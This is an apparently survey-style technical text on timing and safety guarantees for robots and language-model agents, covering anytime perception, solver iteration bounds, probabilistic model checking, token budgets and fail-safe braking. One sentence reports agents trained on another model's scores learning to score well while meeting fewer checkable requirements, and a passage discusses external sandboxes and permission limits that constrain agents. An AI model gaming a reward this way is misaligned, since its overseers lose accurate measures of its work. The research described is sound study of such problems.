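Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 m/s and needs half a meter to brake. Its perception software measures the distance to a stationary obstacle, with an error of at most $0.02/t$ meters after $t$ seconds. The robot covers another $t$ meters while the software runs. It can still stop when the result arrives if the measured distance is at least

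$$t + \frac{0.02}{t} + 0.5.$$

If the software runs for 0.2 seconds, this distance is 0.80 meters. If the scheduler stops the software after 0.05 seconds, the distance is 0.95 meters, because the measurement error is four times as large. An engineer who tested only full-length runs might set the limit at 0.80 meters, and an early stop could then cause a collision. If the scheduler can stop the software at any time between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, the limit has to be 0.95 meters.

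At 3 m/s, the latest stop determines the limit rather than the earliest, because the robot covers 0.6 meters in 0.2 seconds, which outweighs the gain in accuracy. Adding the longest delay to the largest error gives a limit of 1.10 meters at 1 m/s, which is too cautious because no single run can have both.

In a feedback loop, the scheduler picks a new stopping time in every cycle, so the proof has to cover every sequence of stopping times. As with missed deadlines, checking each stopping time separately isn't enough.

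One can prove a weaker claim by assuming that processor time varies at random. Quevedo and Gupta, in *Sequence-based Anytime Control* (2013), give conditions under which a control loop is stable in a statistical sense. When their controller has time to spare, it computes several future commands and stores them. In a cycle when the processor is unavailable, it can use a stored command, while a simpler controller sends a command of zero. *Anytime Control using Input Sequences with Markovian Processor Availability* (2014) studies the same method when the available time follows a Markov chain, so that one busy cycle can make the next more likely to be busy too. The proof doesn't cover every sequence of processor availability, and it depends on the assumed probabilities.

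### Following the error around the loop

Gupta, Choton and Prabhakar, in *Safety Verification of Closed-loop Control System with Anytime Perception*, analyze a robot whose controller chooses, at each step, a command and the time $\tau$ until the next one. Perception has that long to estimate the robot's state, with an error of at most $c/\tau$ for some constant $c$. The controller makes $\tau$ proportional to the distance from the nearest unsafe state, up to a maximum, so the robot reacts faster but estimates its state less accurately when it is close to an unsafe state.

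The analysis computes reachable sets, which contain every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps. It starts from all possible initial states and works out where each command could take the robot. Then it enlarges the result by the perception error to get every estimate the controller might receive, and works out the commands and times that could follow. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe for the steps analyzed, but the proof doesn't cover later ones.

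Gupta and colleagues compute these sets exactly for a simple two-dimensional system with a fixed update time. The set's area stays at 18 without perception error, but with an error of up to 0.2 it reaches 1,201 by the eighth step, and the set has 65,536 corners.

When the update time varies, their practical method computes a larger set that is easier to describe. It doesn't track which states go with which times, and it applies the largest possible error to all of them, much like the 1.10-meter limit above. The area grows from about 2,700 after one step to $3 \times 10^{26}$ after six, and the sixth step takes over five minutes to compute. A set that large would overlap most obstacles, so the method couldn't prove that even a safe robot is safe.

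The program also takes a shortcut that could make it miss some reachable states. It estimates the distance between two shapes from their corners, which can overestimate the distance to danger. For example, a point one meter from the middle of a ten-meter wall is 5.1 meters from either corner. The program then assumes too long a running time and too small an error. The theorem that the computed set contains every reachable state holds only when the program uses the true distance.

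### Letting the controller choose the contract

In *Anytime Computation and Control for Autonomous Systems*, Pant, Abbas and colleagues design perception and control together. They measure perception at several settings and give each setting a contract $(\delta, \varepsilon)$, which means that perception must return an estimate within $\delta$ seconds, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. At every step, the controller computes the best plan under each contract, counting the energy perception would use. It then carries out the first command of the best of these plans and requests that plan's contract for the next camera frame.

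To allow for errors, the controller plans within tighter limits than the real ones. If a drone must stay within 2 meters of a line and its position may be off by 0.1 meters, its plans must stay within 1.9 meters of the line, or closer if there is wind. Pant and colleagues prove that if the first planning problem has a solution and all errors and disturbances stay within their bounds, the drone never breaks its limits. Under the same conditions, every later planning problem also has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility.

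The method was tested on a six-rotor drone that estimates its position by tracking corners in video. Tracking more corners usually gives a more accurate position but takes longer. Compared with a method that didn't design the two parts together, it improved control performance by up to 10% and used 5% to 6% less energy for computation.

The proof depends on the error bounds being correct, and those bounds come from measurements. Pant and colleagues recorded 15 minutes of flight at 20 frames per second, or 18,000 frames, and compared the estimates with those of an accurate motion-capture system. Even if a bound held in every frame and the frames were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 frame in 6,000 exceeds it, which could still be one every five minutes.

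They also measured an object detector with 12 combinations of settings. Some settings were both slower and less accurate than others, so there is no reason to offer them as contracts. The published curve plots the average error against the run time that 10% of runs exceeded. These figures help in choosing a setting, but neither is a worst-case bound.

A second version of the controller allows the drone to break its limits with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the drone could be outside its limits in 18 of 18,000 steps on average, so the designer has to consider the length of the flight when choosing the probability.

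Another option is to learn the contract. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a neural network to describe the uncertainty in a perception result. A controller used the network's output to land a quadcopter safely despite large perception errors. The network can also be wrong, so a proof that uses it is only as reliable as the network.

### Solvers with a known number of steps

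Pant and colleagues treat the controller's own computing time as small and constant, which was true in their experiments. For some controllers, an engineer can prove an upper bound on this time. Many predictive controllers solve a quadratic program at each step, which means they minimize a function with squared terms subject to linear constraints. The solver improves its answer in iterations, so the engineer needs a bound on the number of iterations that holds for every state the system may be in. Multiplying that bound by the worst-case execution time of one iteration gives a bound in seconds.

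Stefan Richter, Colin Jones and Manfred Morari derived such a bound for the fast gradient method, which moves the answer repeatedly in the direction that lowers the cost. In simplified form, the excess cost after $i$ iterations is at most

$$\Delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\right)^i,$$

where $\Delta$ covers the worst starting error over all permitted states and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the cost curves in different directions. If $\Delta$ is 10 and $\kappa$ is 100, each iteration cuts the bound by 10%, and 66 iterations bring it below 0.01. At 20 microseconds per iteration, that takes 1.3 milliseconds.

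This bound also provides a guarantee for an interruptible solver. If the scheduler stops the solver after 33 iterations, the excess cost is at most 0.31. The bound applies to problems that limit only the commands, where the solver can push every intermediate answer back inside the limits. If a problem also limits the system's future states, an unfinished answer may violate those limits.

Active-set methods can find the exact optimum in a finite number of iterations. They start with a guess about which limits the optimum will touch, solve the resulting simpler problem, and correct the guess. Suppose a controller's ideal acceleration is $w$, but it may use only values between $-1$ and $1$. The first iteration ignores the limits and finds the answer if $w$ is between them. Otherwise, the second iteration sets the acceleration to the limit nearer to $w$, so the method never needs more than two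 iterations for this problem.

Gionata Cimini and Alberto Bemporad showed how to do this count for realistic problems. Their method divides the possible states into regions in which the solver goes through the same sequence of guesses, then finds the longest sequence. Daniel Arnström and Daniel Axehill extended the approach to a broader family of active-set methods. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, but the engineer does the analysis before switching on the controller. More recently, Liang Wu and Richard Braatz described a solver for problems with command limits. Its number of iterations depends only on the number of variables and the required accuracy, so the engineer doesn't need to survey the states.

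For such problems, engineers can prove that the controller meets the requirement "find the best action in time." "Best" here means best according to the controller's model and cost function, over the period it plans for. The problem must also be convex, which means among other things that the average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Steering around a nurse isn't a convex problem, because the controller may pass her on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans runs into her.

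### "Delivered within 120 seconds"

Engineers can use model checking to determine whether a whole delivery will arrive on time, which bounds on single components don't show. In model checking, a program examines all possible behaviors of a model of the system.

One suitable model is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can be limited to times when a clock is in some range. For example, a ward door might open between 5 and 30 seconds after the robot sends a request. If the trip includes 40 seconds of driving and two such doors, it takes at most 100 seconds, so it always meets a deadline of 120. With a third door it could take 130 seconds, and the checker would report a run that misses the deadline. Although a clock can have infinitely many values, the checker can sort them into finitely many groups whose members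 allow the same future behavior.

A timed automaton has no probabilities, so one very unlikely delay is enough to break the requirement. Probabilistic model checking allows a requirement such as

$$P_{\ge 0.95}\,[\,F^{\le 120}\ \text{delivered}\,],$$

which means "with probability at least 0.95, the robot delivers within 120 seconds". The $F$ stands for "finally", or eventually.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes model a robot in a care home whose central area is sometimes crowded in *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*. One move there takes about 15 seconds with probability 0.8 and 90 seconds with probability 0.2. Suppose a delivery consists of two such moves with independent delays. It takes longer than 120 seconds only if both moves are slow, which has probability 0.04, so the robot arrives on time with probability 0.96 and meets the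 requirement. With three moves, the robot is late if at least two are slow, and the probability of arriving on time falls to 0.896. The robot then fails the requirement, even though its average time is 90 seconds, well below the deadline.

In this model, the scheduler chooses whether to interrupt the planner. Suppose the planner returns the two-move route if it runs to the end, but the three-move route if the scheduler stops it early. The checker computes the lowest probability over all the scheduler's possible choices, which is 0.896, so the robot fails the requirement. If the designer can show that the scheduler stops the planner early on only 10% of trips, whatever the traffic, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.896 = 0.954$, and the robot passes.

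### Service robots with calculated odds

The care-home robot has to bring water to staff by a deadline, and it can entertain patients if there is time. Calculating its chance of finishing by the deadline requires including the elapsed time in every state of the model. In one version, this increases the number of states from 165,312 to 10.5 million for a 20-minute deadline and to 20.4 million for a 30-minute deadline. Solving the larger models took over an hour.

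Lacerda and colleagues therefore first solve the problem without a clock, looking for policies that balance a short expected time and high entertainment value well. They discard every action that none of these policies uses, then add the clock to the rest. This removes over 95% of the states and makes the whole calculation at least about twice as fast. In the worst case, the robot earned 73% of the entertainment value possible for the same chance of being on time. The calculated chance of being on time is still correct for the model, because the shortcut affects only which policies the program considers.

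They also found that the policy with the highest possible chance of meeting the deadline ignores the patients completely, even when entertaining them would hardly lower the chance of meeting it. Accepting 99% of the highest chance greatly increased entertainment.

Sometimes a robot can't be sure of finishing its task. In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that must visit three rooms and avoid one location, such as a fire exit. Each room's door is open with probability 0.9. The direct route has a 20% chance of taking the robot to the forbidden location, so the best policy takes a detour and succeeds with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A requirement of 0.95 is therefore impossible to meet in this model, and the designer can find this out before building anything.

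If a door is closed, the robot still visits the other rooms. The method first maximizes the chance of completing the task, then maximizes the amount completed, and finally minimizes the expected time. In the example, the expected time is 18.3 seconds when the robot succeeds and 14.6 when it fails, because a robot that finds a door closed has less to do. Failed runs would therefore score better than successful ones under a requirement on average time alone.

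Robots used this method in offices and an elder-care facility for up to four months at a time. For a delivery task in a building of over 2,000 square meters, the model had 10,976 states, and the robot built it, solved it and prepared the policy in under seven seconds. This is fast enough for choosing a route, but a faster layer must handle avoiding people on the way. For this task, the paper gives model sizes and planning times but doesn't compare calculated success rates with actual ones. The calculated rates rely on learned estimates of how often each move succeeds at a given time of day, so this comparison would be the best evidence that a guarantee holds in the building as well as in the model.

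Teams of robots are much harder to check than single robots. Faruq (2021), in *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty*, notes that each additional robot increases the number of states, actions and ways to divide tasks among the robots. Two robots with 10,976 states apiece have about 120 million joint states.

### When the checker itself approximates

Some tools estimate probabilities instead of calculating them. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, plan for a rescue robot that finds a fallen person and must ask either a bystander or a professional for help. Their requirement combines a cost with a safety condition:

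$$\text{minimize the expected cost, subject to } P(\text{reach the goal with cost} \le B) \ge p.$$

Here $B$ might be the longest acceptable response time. The tool, UPPAAL Stratego, estimates this probability by simulating many runs. If 960 of 1,000 simulated rescues succeed, the true probability could easily be slightly below 0.95. The model also depends on a prediction of whether the bystander will agree to help.

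Tools that calculate probabilities can have larger errors. They usually use value iteration. To find the probability of reaching some state, this method starts with an estimate of 1 for that state and 0 for every other. It then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the average over the possible next states, and stops when the estimates hardly change. A small change can mean that the estimates are nearly right or that they are improving slowly.

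Suppose that in each second a badly designed robot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting something and the same chance of finishing its shift. The two are equally likely to come first, so the probability of a collision during the shift is 0.5. Value iteration updates its estimate $x$ by

$$x_{new} = 0.0005 + 0.999\,x.$$

The first update raises $x$ from 0 to 0.0005. If the tool stops when the change is below 0.001, it stops after this update and reports a collision probability of 0.0005. The robot would pass a requirement of "at most 0.001" even though it crashes in half its shifts. Stopping when the relative change is below 0.001 is better but still gives only about 0.25.

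Interval iteration, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege introduced for these models, fixes this by also computing an upper bound. The upper bound starts at 1 and uses the same update rule. After one update, the bounds are 0.0005 and 0.9995, and the wide gap shows that the calculation is far from finished. After 6,905 updates, they are less than 0.001 apart, on either side of 0.5. The tool can accept the robot once the upper bound is below the permitted probability, or reject it once the lower bound is above that probability.

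If the robot can choose to wait forever in some state, waiting preserves that state's estimate, so an upper bound of 1 may never fall. Before computing the upper bound, the tool must therefore find groups of states in which the robot can remain forever and merge each group into a single state. Rounding errors can also make the bounds invalid unless the tool rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

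Requirements with a deadline largely avoid the stopping problem. If every action takes at least one second, nothing after the 120th action can affect whether the robot delivers within 120 seconds, so the calculation ends there. The problem arises with requirements that have no time limit, such as "the robot never hits anyone before it finishes its shift".

### Planners that invent their behavior as they go

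Model checking requires a list of states, actions, and the possible outcomes of each action. Foster argues that many new software agents have no such model. Given a goal in ordinary language and a set of tools, they work out what to do while running, including what a tool will do or whether an action is reversible. There is no finished policy to check beforehand, so any proof has to be about the policy generator, the component that produces policies.

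Foster's criteria for judging such an agent's behavior over time include satisficing thresholds and regret bounds, where regret is measured against an optimal policy with full information. Another criterion is a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. Temporal properties concern sequences of events. For example, an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments and should eventually respond to every urgent request.

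If the agent fails to meet one of these criteria, its operators also need a record of the observations and decisions that led to the failure. Without that record, they may know that a long series of reasonable-looking steps went wrong but not where.

To prove a safety envelope directly, an engineer would have to show that no policy the generator could produce would take the agent outside it. Foster considers this probably intractable, or possible only in trivial cases, such as an agent with no permission to do anything. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the generator, which prevents forbidden actions whatever the generator proposes. The engineer then has to verify only that mechanism. Run-time assurance takes the same approach for aircraft. For an agent with an interruptible planner, the mechanism might be a sandbox, a permission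 system or a spending limit.

Such a mechanism has to act before a violation occurs. Suppose an agent may spend $20, has already spent $18, and is about to make a request that could cost up to $5. The mechanism can prevent overspending by checking that maximum and refusing the request, but not by adding up the bills afterward. It therefore needs a reliable upper bound on the cost of every action, much as the robot needed one on its perception error. Without these bounds, it must either refuse every action whose maximum cost is uncertain or let some violations through.

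The mechanism also can't check anything that its rules or inputs leave out. An engineer could prove that a hospital robot's drug drawer opens only after a nurse scans a badge, but that rule wouldn't prevent the robot from bringing the wrong drug to an authorized nurse. If the mechanism relies on the same faulty camera as the planner, it may permit a movement that the rule was meant to forbid. Stopping a harmful combination of individually acceptable actions requires a rule about the whole sequence.

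Refusing actions also can't make an agent do its job. Evidence that the medicine will arrive has to come from somewhere else, such as a second controller that can complete the delivery by itself or a large number of test missions.

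## Language-model agents that reason while the world moves

Test missions are often the main evidence about how an agent that plans with a large language model behaves. It is also unusually hard to limit how long such an agent takes to respond. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens, and starts its answer only after producing a marker that ends the reasoning, which it is not guaranteed to produce.

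Reasoning models sometimes fail to stop reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that several open models repeat the same text endlessly when they choose tokens with little randomness, and that most do so more often on harder problems. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), such loops usually begin when the model gets stuck, and the repetition then reinforces itself. A reasoning model therefore has no worst-case execution time unless someone imposes one, usually with a token budget, which caps the number of tokens it may produce.

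### What a token budget guarantees

If the first token appears within $t_0$ seconds and the model then produces at least $r$ tokens per second, a cap of $k$ tokens means that it stops by

$$t_0 + \frac{k}{r}.$$

At 10 tokens per second, a cap of 256 tokens takes about 26 seconds.

A hard limit guarantees that the model stops, but the model may stop before it answers. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation describes a hard limit that covers both thinking and the answer, so a model can use it all on thinking. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page describes an older setting with a separate thinking budget, but that budget is a target that the model may miss.

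Budget forcing is stricter because the software inserts the end marker itself when the thinking reaches its limit, and the model has to answer from whatever it has worked out. This makes the model roughly an interruptible algorithm, but without a guaranteed performance profile. Budget forcing can also fail outright. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that sometimes kept correcting itself after the cutoff and ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

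Converting tokens to seconds requires knowing $r$, which depends on what else the computer is doing. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Each thinking answer was generated at about half the speed and started later, so the longest answer that fit into 45 seconds fell from roughly 1,500 tokens to 600. The share of thinking answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, so an operator monitoring only total output would have seen an improvement.

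### Acting on unfinished thoughts

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that continue while the agent reasons. The agent crosses a road with moving cars, steers a snake toward food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who acts independently. The game advances each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

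The experiments tested a fast model that answers without long reasoning (DeepSeek V3), a slow reasoning model (DeepSeek R1), and a system called AgileThinker that combines the two. In AgileThinker, the slow model plans continuously. Near the end of each game step, the fast model reads the current game state and the slow model's thoughts so far, finished or not, and picks an action. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games.

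| Tokens per game step | Fast model | Slow model | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow model alone does slightly better when it has plenty of time. Its score falls sharply under time pressure because it carries out plans made for a situation that has since changed. In one game, the snake kept moving while the model was thinking, and the plan then steered it into a wall.

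Budget forcing didn't fix the slow model's performance. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, because the cutoff usually left it without a usable action. With 8,000 tokens, it beat the fast model on the cooking task, 0.66 to 0.37, but still scored zero on the road task. Wen and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded the thinking budget they gave it.

Measuring time in tokens makes the results independent of hardware, and running time in the experiments rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens. But at about 0.047 seconds per token, 8,000 tokens take over six minutes, and even at the hardest setting the cars move only once every three minutes. AgileThinker kept its lead in repeat games with a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes, far longer than a robot in a corridor has to act.

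### Strong models with the clock running

Software agents face deadlines too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Time in the simulation passes while the model generates its answer. In one time-sensitive task, the agent must ask some colleagues who will order a cab, and order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

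At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. With less reasoning, it did worse on ordinary tasks but better on time-sensitive ones, scoring 2.3% at the low setting and 5.2% at the minimal one. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during generation, GPT-5's time-sensitive score at the highest setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains many of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of these tasks with the clock stopped.

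Those models date from 2025. Newer ones are much better at the decisions themselves, but the problem remains. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models on changing situations such as a support call, where software must pause the recording while a customer reads out card details. Each decision stays in force until the next one arrives. When time was ignored, GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting was right 99.9% of the time. When time counted, the decision in force was correct only 49.5% of the time, averaged over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

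Even a short delay can leave outdated decisions in force for much of the time. If the right decision changes 20 times in two minutes and each correct answer takes two seconds, an outdated decision is in force for 40 of the 120 seconds. A fast decision model called Jev, which answers in about a quarter of a second, was right 62.4% of the time without a clock and 58.5% with one. The best system in the study let Astra correct another fast model and reached 69.5%. Such pairs need a rule for which answer to use when the two models conflict. In one test with updates every second, letting slow answers overwrite newer fast ones lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4%.

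*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal in six video games. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of them when the game paused for each answer. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average to 24.2. Like the designer of a bounded-optimal program, GPT-6.1-sol did this slow reasoning when no immediate response was needed.

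### How much quality to give up for speed

The best compromise between speed and accuracy differs from task to task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran models of different sizes in a stock-trading simulation and the fighting game Street Fighter. They also sped models up by storing some of the models' numbers with fewer bits, which makes the answers less accurate.

In trading, a model with 14 billion parameters that took 0.80 seconds per decision earned 23.1% in a day. Further compressing a fifth of its layers cut the delay to 0.71 seconds and raised the yield to 26.5%, but doing the same to two fifths cut the delay to 0.62 seconds and lowered the yield to 12.9%. A model half the size answered in 0.39 seconds and lost money. In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters did best, at about 0.2 seconds per move. Going faster than that gains nothing, because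 a character needs that long to complete a move. The trading yields come from two stocks on a single day, under an assumed rule about how much faster traders gain, so they show that there is a best balance between speed and decision quality but don't predict what a trader would earn.

For reasoning models, a designer can badly misjudge this point by measuring speed and quality separately, then multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with rejection as the fallback. With thinking on, 45% of its answers met a deadline of 2.1 seconds, and the average answer was worth 0.16 more than rejecting. The product is 0.073, but the actual gain from on-time answers, averaged over all samples, was only 0.023. On-time answers were worth 0.05 more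 than rejecting on average, while late ones would have been worth 0.25 more, probably because the model thinks longest in cases where the fallback is wrong.

The same calculation can also err in the opposite direction. It understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds when a late answer was assumed to lead to accepting the sample. A test should therefore score the action the system actually carries out, including any fallback action it takes when an answer is late.

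### Training models to choose how long to think

*L1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a length the user requests. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts a marker into the model's reasoning each time the model uses another eighth of its budget, to show how much remains. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains agents to work with actual time instead of computation steps, which suits agents that also have to wait for their tools.

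A user who sets a reasoning budget still has to know how much reasoning each situation needs. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) train a small model to decide this by having it play Frogger and Snake, which keep running while it reasons. The model receives new observations as it reasons, so it can revise its decision before acting. Training starts with slow games and gradually speeds them up.

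When the time between game updates fell from 400 tokens to 50, these models lost 18% of their reward on familiar tasks and 31% on tasks absent from training. Models trained with budget forcing lost 43% and 54%, and models trained in games that wait for the player lost at least 97%. On familiar Snake tasks at the highest speed, training in moving games raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding observations during thinking raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar Snake task, gradually increasing the speed raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60.

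The training reward has to measure results. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained conversational agents with scores from another language model. The agents learned to think with one-sixth to one-fifth as many tokens and scored well, but when thinking they met fewer of the requirements that a program could check.

### Braking whether or not the answer has come

Training can make long delays rarer but does not rule them out. Iqbal assumes the answer may never come and applies fail-safe planning to a delivery robot that uses a language model. The model, Qwen3-4B, must interpret either a sign that closes a corridor or a delivery request that doesn't state the destination outright. If it answers immediately, it sends the robot into a closed corridor about one time in four. Full reasoning cuts this to about one in a hundred, but can take most of a minute on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for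 robots.

While the model thinks, the robot follows its old plan. A separate program considers braking now, in 0.2 seconds, in 0.4 seconds and so on up to 10 seconds, and predicts the robot's path for each choice. The staleness deadline is the latest braking time for which the whole path is clear. In simplified form,

$$T_{safe} = \max\{\, s : h(\bar{x}_s(\tau)) \ge \Delta_s(\tau) \text{ at every checked moment } \tau \text{ while the robot moves} \,\}.$$

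Here $\bar{x}_s(\tau)$ is the robot's predicted state at time $\tau$ if it starts braking at time $s$, and $\Delta_s(\tau)$ is how far the robot may stray from that prediction. The function $h$ gives the distance to the nearest wall or pedestrian. Each pedestrian counts as a disc that grows with time, because predictions further ahead are less accurate.

Take the hospital robot and the nurse, six meters apart and walking or rolling toward each other at 1 m/s. Without margins for error, the robot had to brake within 2.25 seconds. Suppose the nurse's disc grows by 0.2 meters per second and the robot may stray by 0.1 meters. If the robot brakes at time $s$, it stops one second later, and the condition becomes

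$$(s + 0.5) + (s + 1) + 0.2(s+1) + 0.1 \le 6.$$

So $s$ is at most 1.91, and the latest braking time on the list that passes the check is 1.8 seconds. The robot brakes then, even if the model is in the middle of a sentence. If no braking time passes the check, the robot brakes immediately.

When an answer does arrive, a conventional planner uses it to compute a new route, and the robot adopts that route only if it passes the same check in time.

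### Margins from past errors

Pek and Althoff's car accounts for every legal movement of other people, but over most of a minute a pedestrian could reach any part of the corridor. Iqbal instead sets the margins from the errors of earlier predictions, using split conformal prediction.

Suppose we predict pedestrians' paths in 99 simulated scenes and record the worst error in each, scaled to allow for the growth of the disc. We then make the disc just large enough to cover the 90th smallest of these errors. If a new scene comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that this error falls outside the disc is at most 10%. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

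The margin for the robot's own deviations comes, in the same way, from simulated periods of thinking. If the two margins fail with probabilities of at most $\delta$ and $\zeta$, both hold with probability at least $1 - \delta - \zeta$. The guarantee covers one new stretch of driving, so the chance of at least one failure can be higher over a mission with several stretches. The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong turns or late deliveries.

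### Testing a token budget

For these reasons Iqbal also tests whole missions and sets three targets. At most 3% of missions may have a close call, which means touching a wall or a person while moving, or passing within 10 centimeters of one. At most 5% may end in a wrong decision, such as entering a closed corridor or failing to deliver. At most 10% may be late.

Each candidate policy, such as "think for at most 256 tokens", runs on $N = 1{,}500$ simulated missions. Let $n$ be the number of missions with some loss and $\gamma$ the target for it. If the true rate were exactly $\gamma$, the probability of seeing $n$ or fewer would be

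$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{N}{j}\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{N-j}.$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the true rate is below the target. The policy passes if $p$ is at most $0.05/9$, or about 0.0056, for all three losses.

If the true rate of wrong decisions were 5%, there would be 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The cutoff is about 2.54 standard deviations below that average, at 53.6, so 53 wrong decisions pass and 54 fail. An exact calculation gives the same result.

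| Loss | Target | Average number at the target | Most that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 3% | 45 | 28 (1.9%) |
| Wrong decisions | 5% | 75 | 53 (3.5%) |
| Late arrivals | 10% | 150 | 120 (8.0%) |

The cutoff is strict because testing many policies gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck. Each combination of task and computer has seven policies, four with fixed budgets and three that choose a budget for each question. A policy that truly misses a target passes with probability at most $0.05/9$, so the chance that any of the seven passes wrongly is at most $7 \times 0.05/9$, or 3.9%. Two more fixed budgets, added as exploratory follow-ups, must meet the same cutoff, but this guarantee doesn't cover them.

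Because the test is this cautious, acceptable policies often fail it. A policy with a true wrong-decision rate of 4% meets the target but has only about a 20% chance of making 53 or fewer wrong decisions in 1,500 missions. At a true rate of 3%, the chance is about 90%. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a budget is bad.

### Which budgets passed

Immediate answers produced too many wrong decisions on every computer. Full reasoning passed on a fast desktop computer and on an Orin running no other tasks. It failed when the Orin also processed camera images, because too many missions were late.

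| Computer | Tokens per second | Corridor signs | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 39 | Full reasoning passed | Full reasoning passed |
| Orin, idle | 10 | Full reasoning passed | Full reasoning passed |
| Orin, busy | 5.9 | Only the 256-token budget passed | All three rules that choose a budget passed |

For deliveries on the busy Orin, the three rules set a budget of 640 tokens for nearly every question, so they were almost the same as a fixed budget. The rows aren't directly comparable because missions on the Orin had deadlines twice as long.

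Following the old plan until the deadline also saved time. For signs on the desktop, with 256 tokens, it led to 64% fewer late missions than braking as soon as the model began reasoning.

### What the test leaves open

No policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions, far below the limit of 28. But that target counts contact only while the robot is moving, so it leaves out the 23% of missions in which pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. The margins don't prevent such contacts. In the nurse example, they give her only 0.9 seconds to avoid the robot after it stops. If contacts with the stopped robot had counted as close calls, an average policy would have had about 345, far over the limit. Even with correct statistics, a policy can pass when it shouldn't if the list of losses omits something that matters.

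The test also assumes that future missions come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, which all took place in one building with four pedestrians whose movements the robot could observe. An error rate averaged over many signs can be misleading in a hospital that has only ten. The recorded answers came from a model that always picks its most likely next token, so it will tend to misread the same sign the same way every time. If the robot passes that sign daily, its error rate there could be close to 100%.

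To check the simulations, Iqbal ran 600 missions in which a real Orin controlled a simulated robot while the model was thinking. In 32 of them, the live run or its replay from recorded answers had at least one of the three losses. The live run and the replay agreed on all three losses in 24 of those 32. Contacts with the stopped robot were more common in the live runs, at 32%, partly because the Orin often couldn't check new routes in time. For signs on the busy Orin, 9 of 150 live missions (6%) ended in a wrong decision. The target was 5%, but 150 missions are too few to show whether the true rate is above it.

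A pass applies only to the hardware load in the test, as the difference between the idle and the busy Orin shows. The robot can measure its own tokens per second. If the rate falls below the one in the test, it can switch to a budget that passed at a lower rate, or stop accepting deliveries if no such budget exists.
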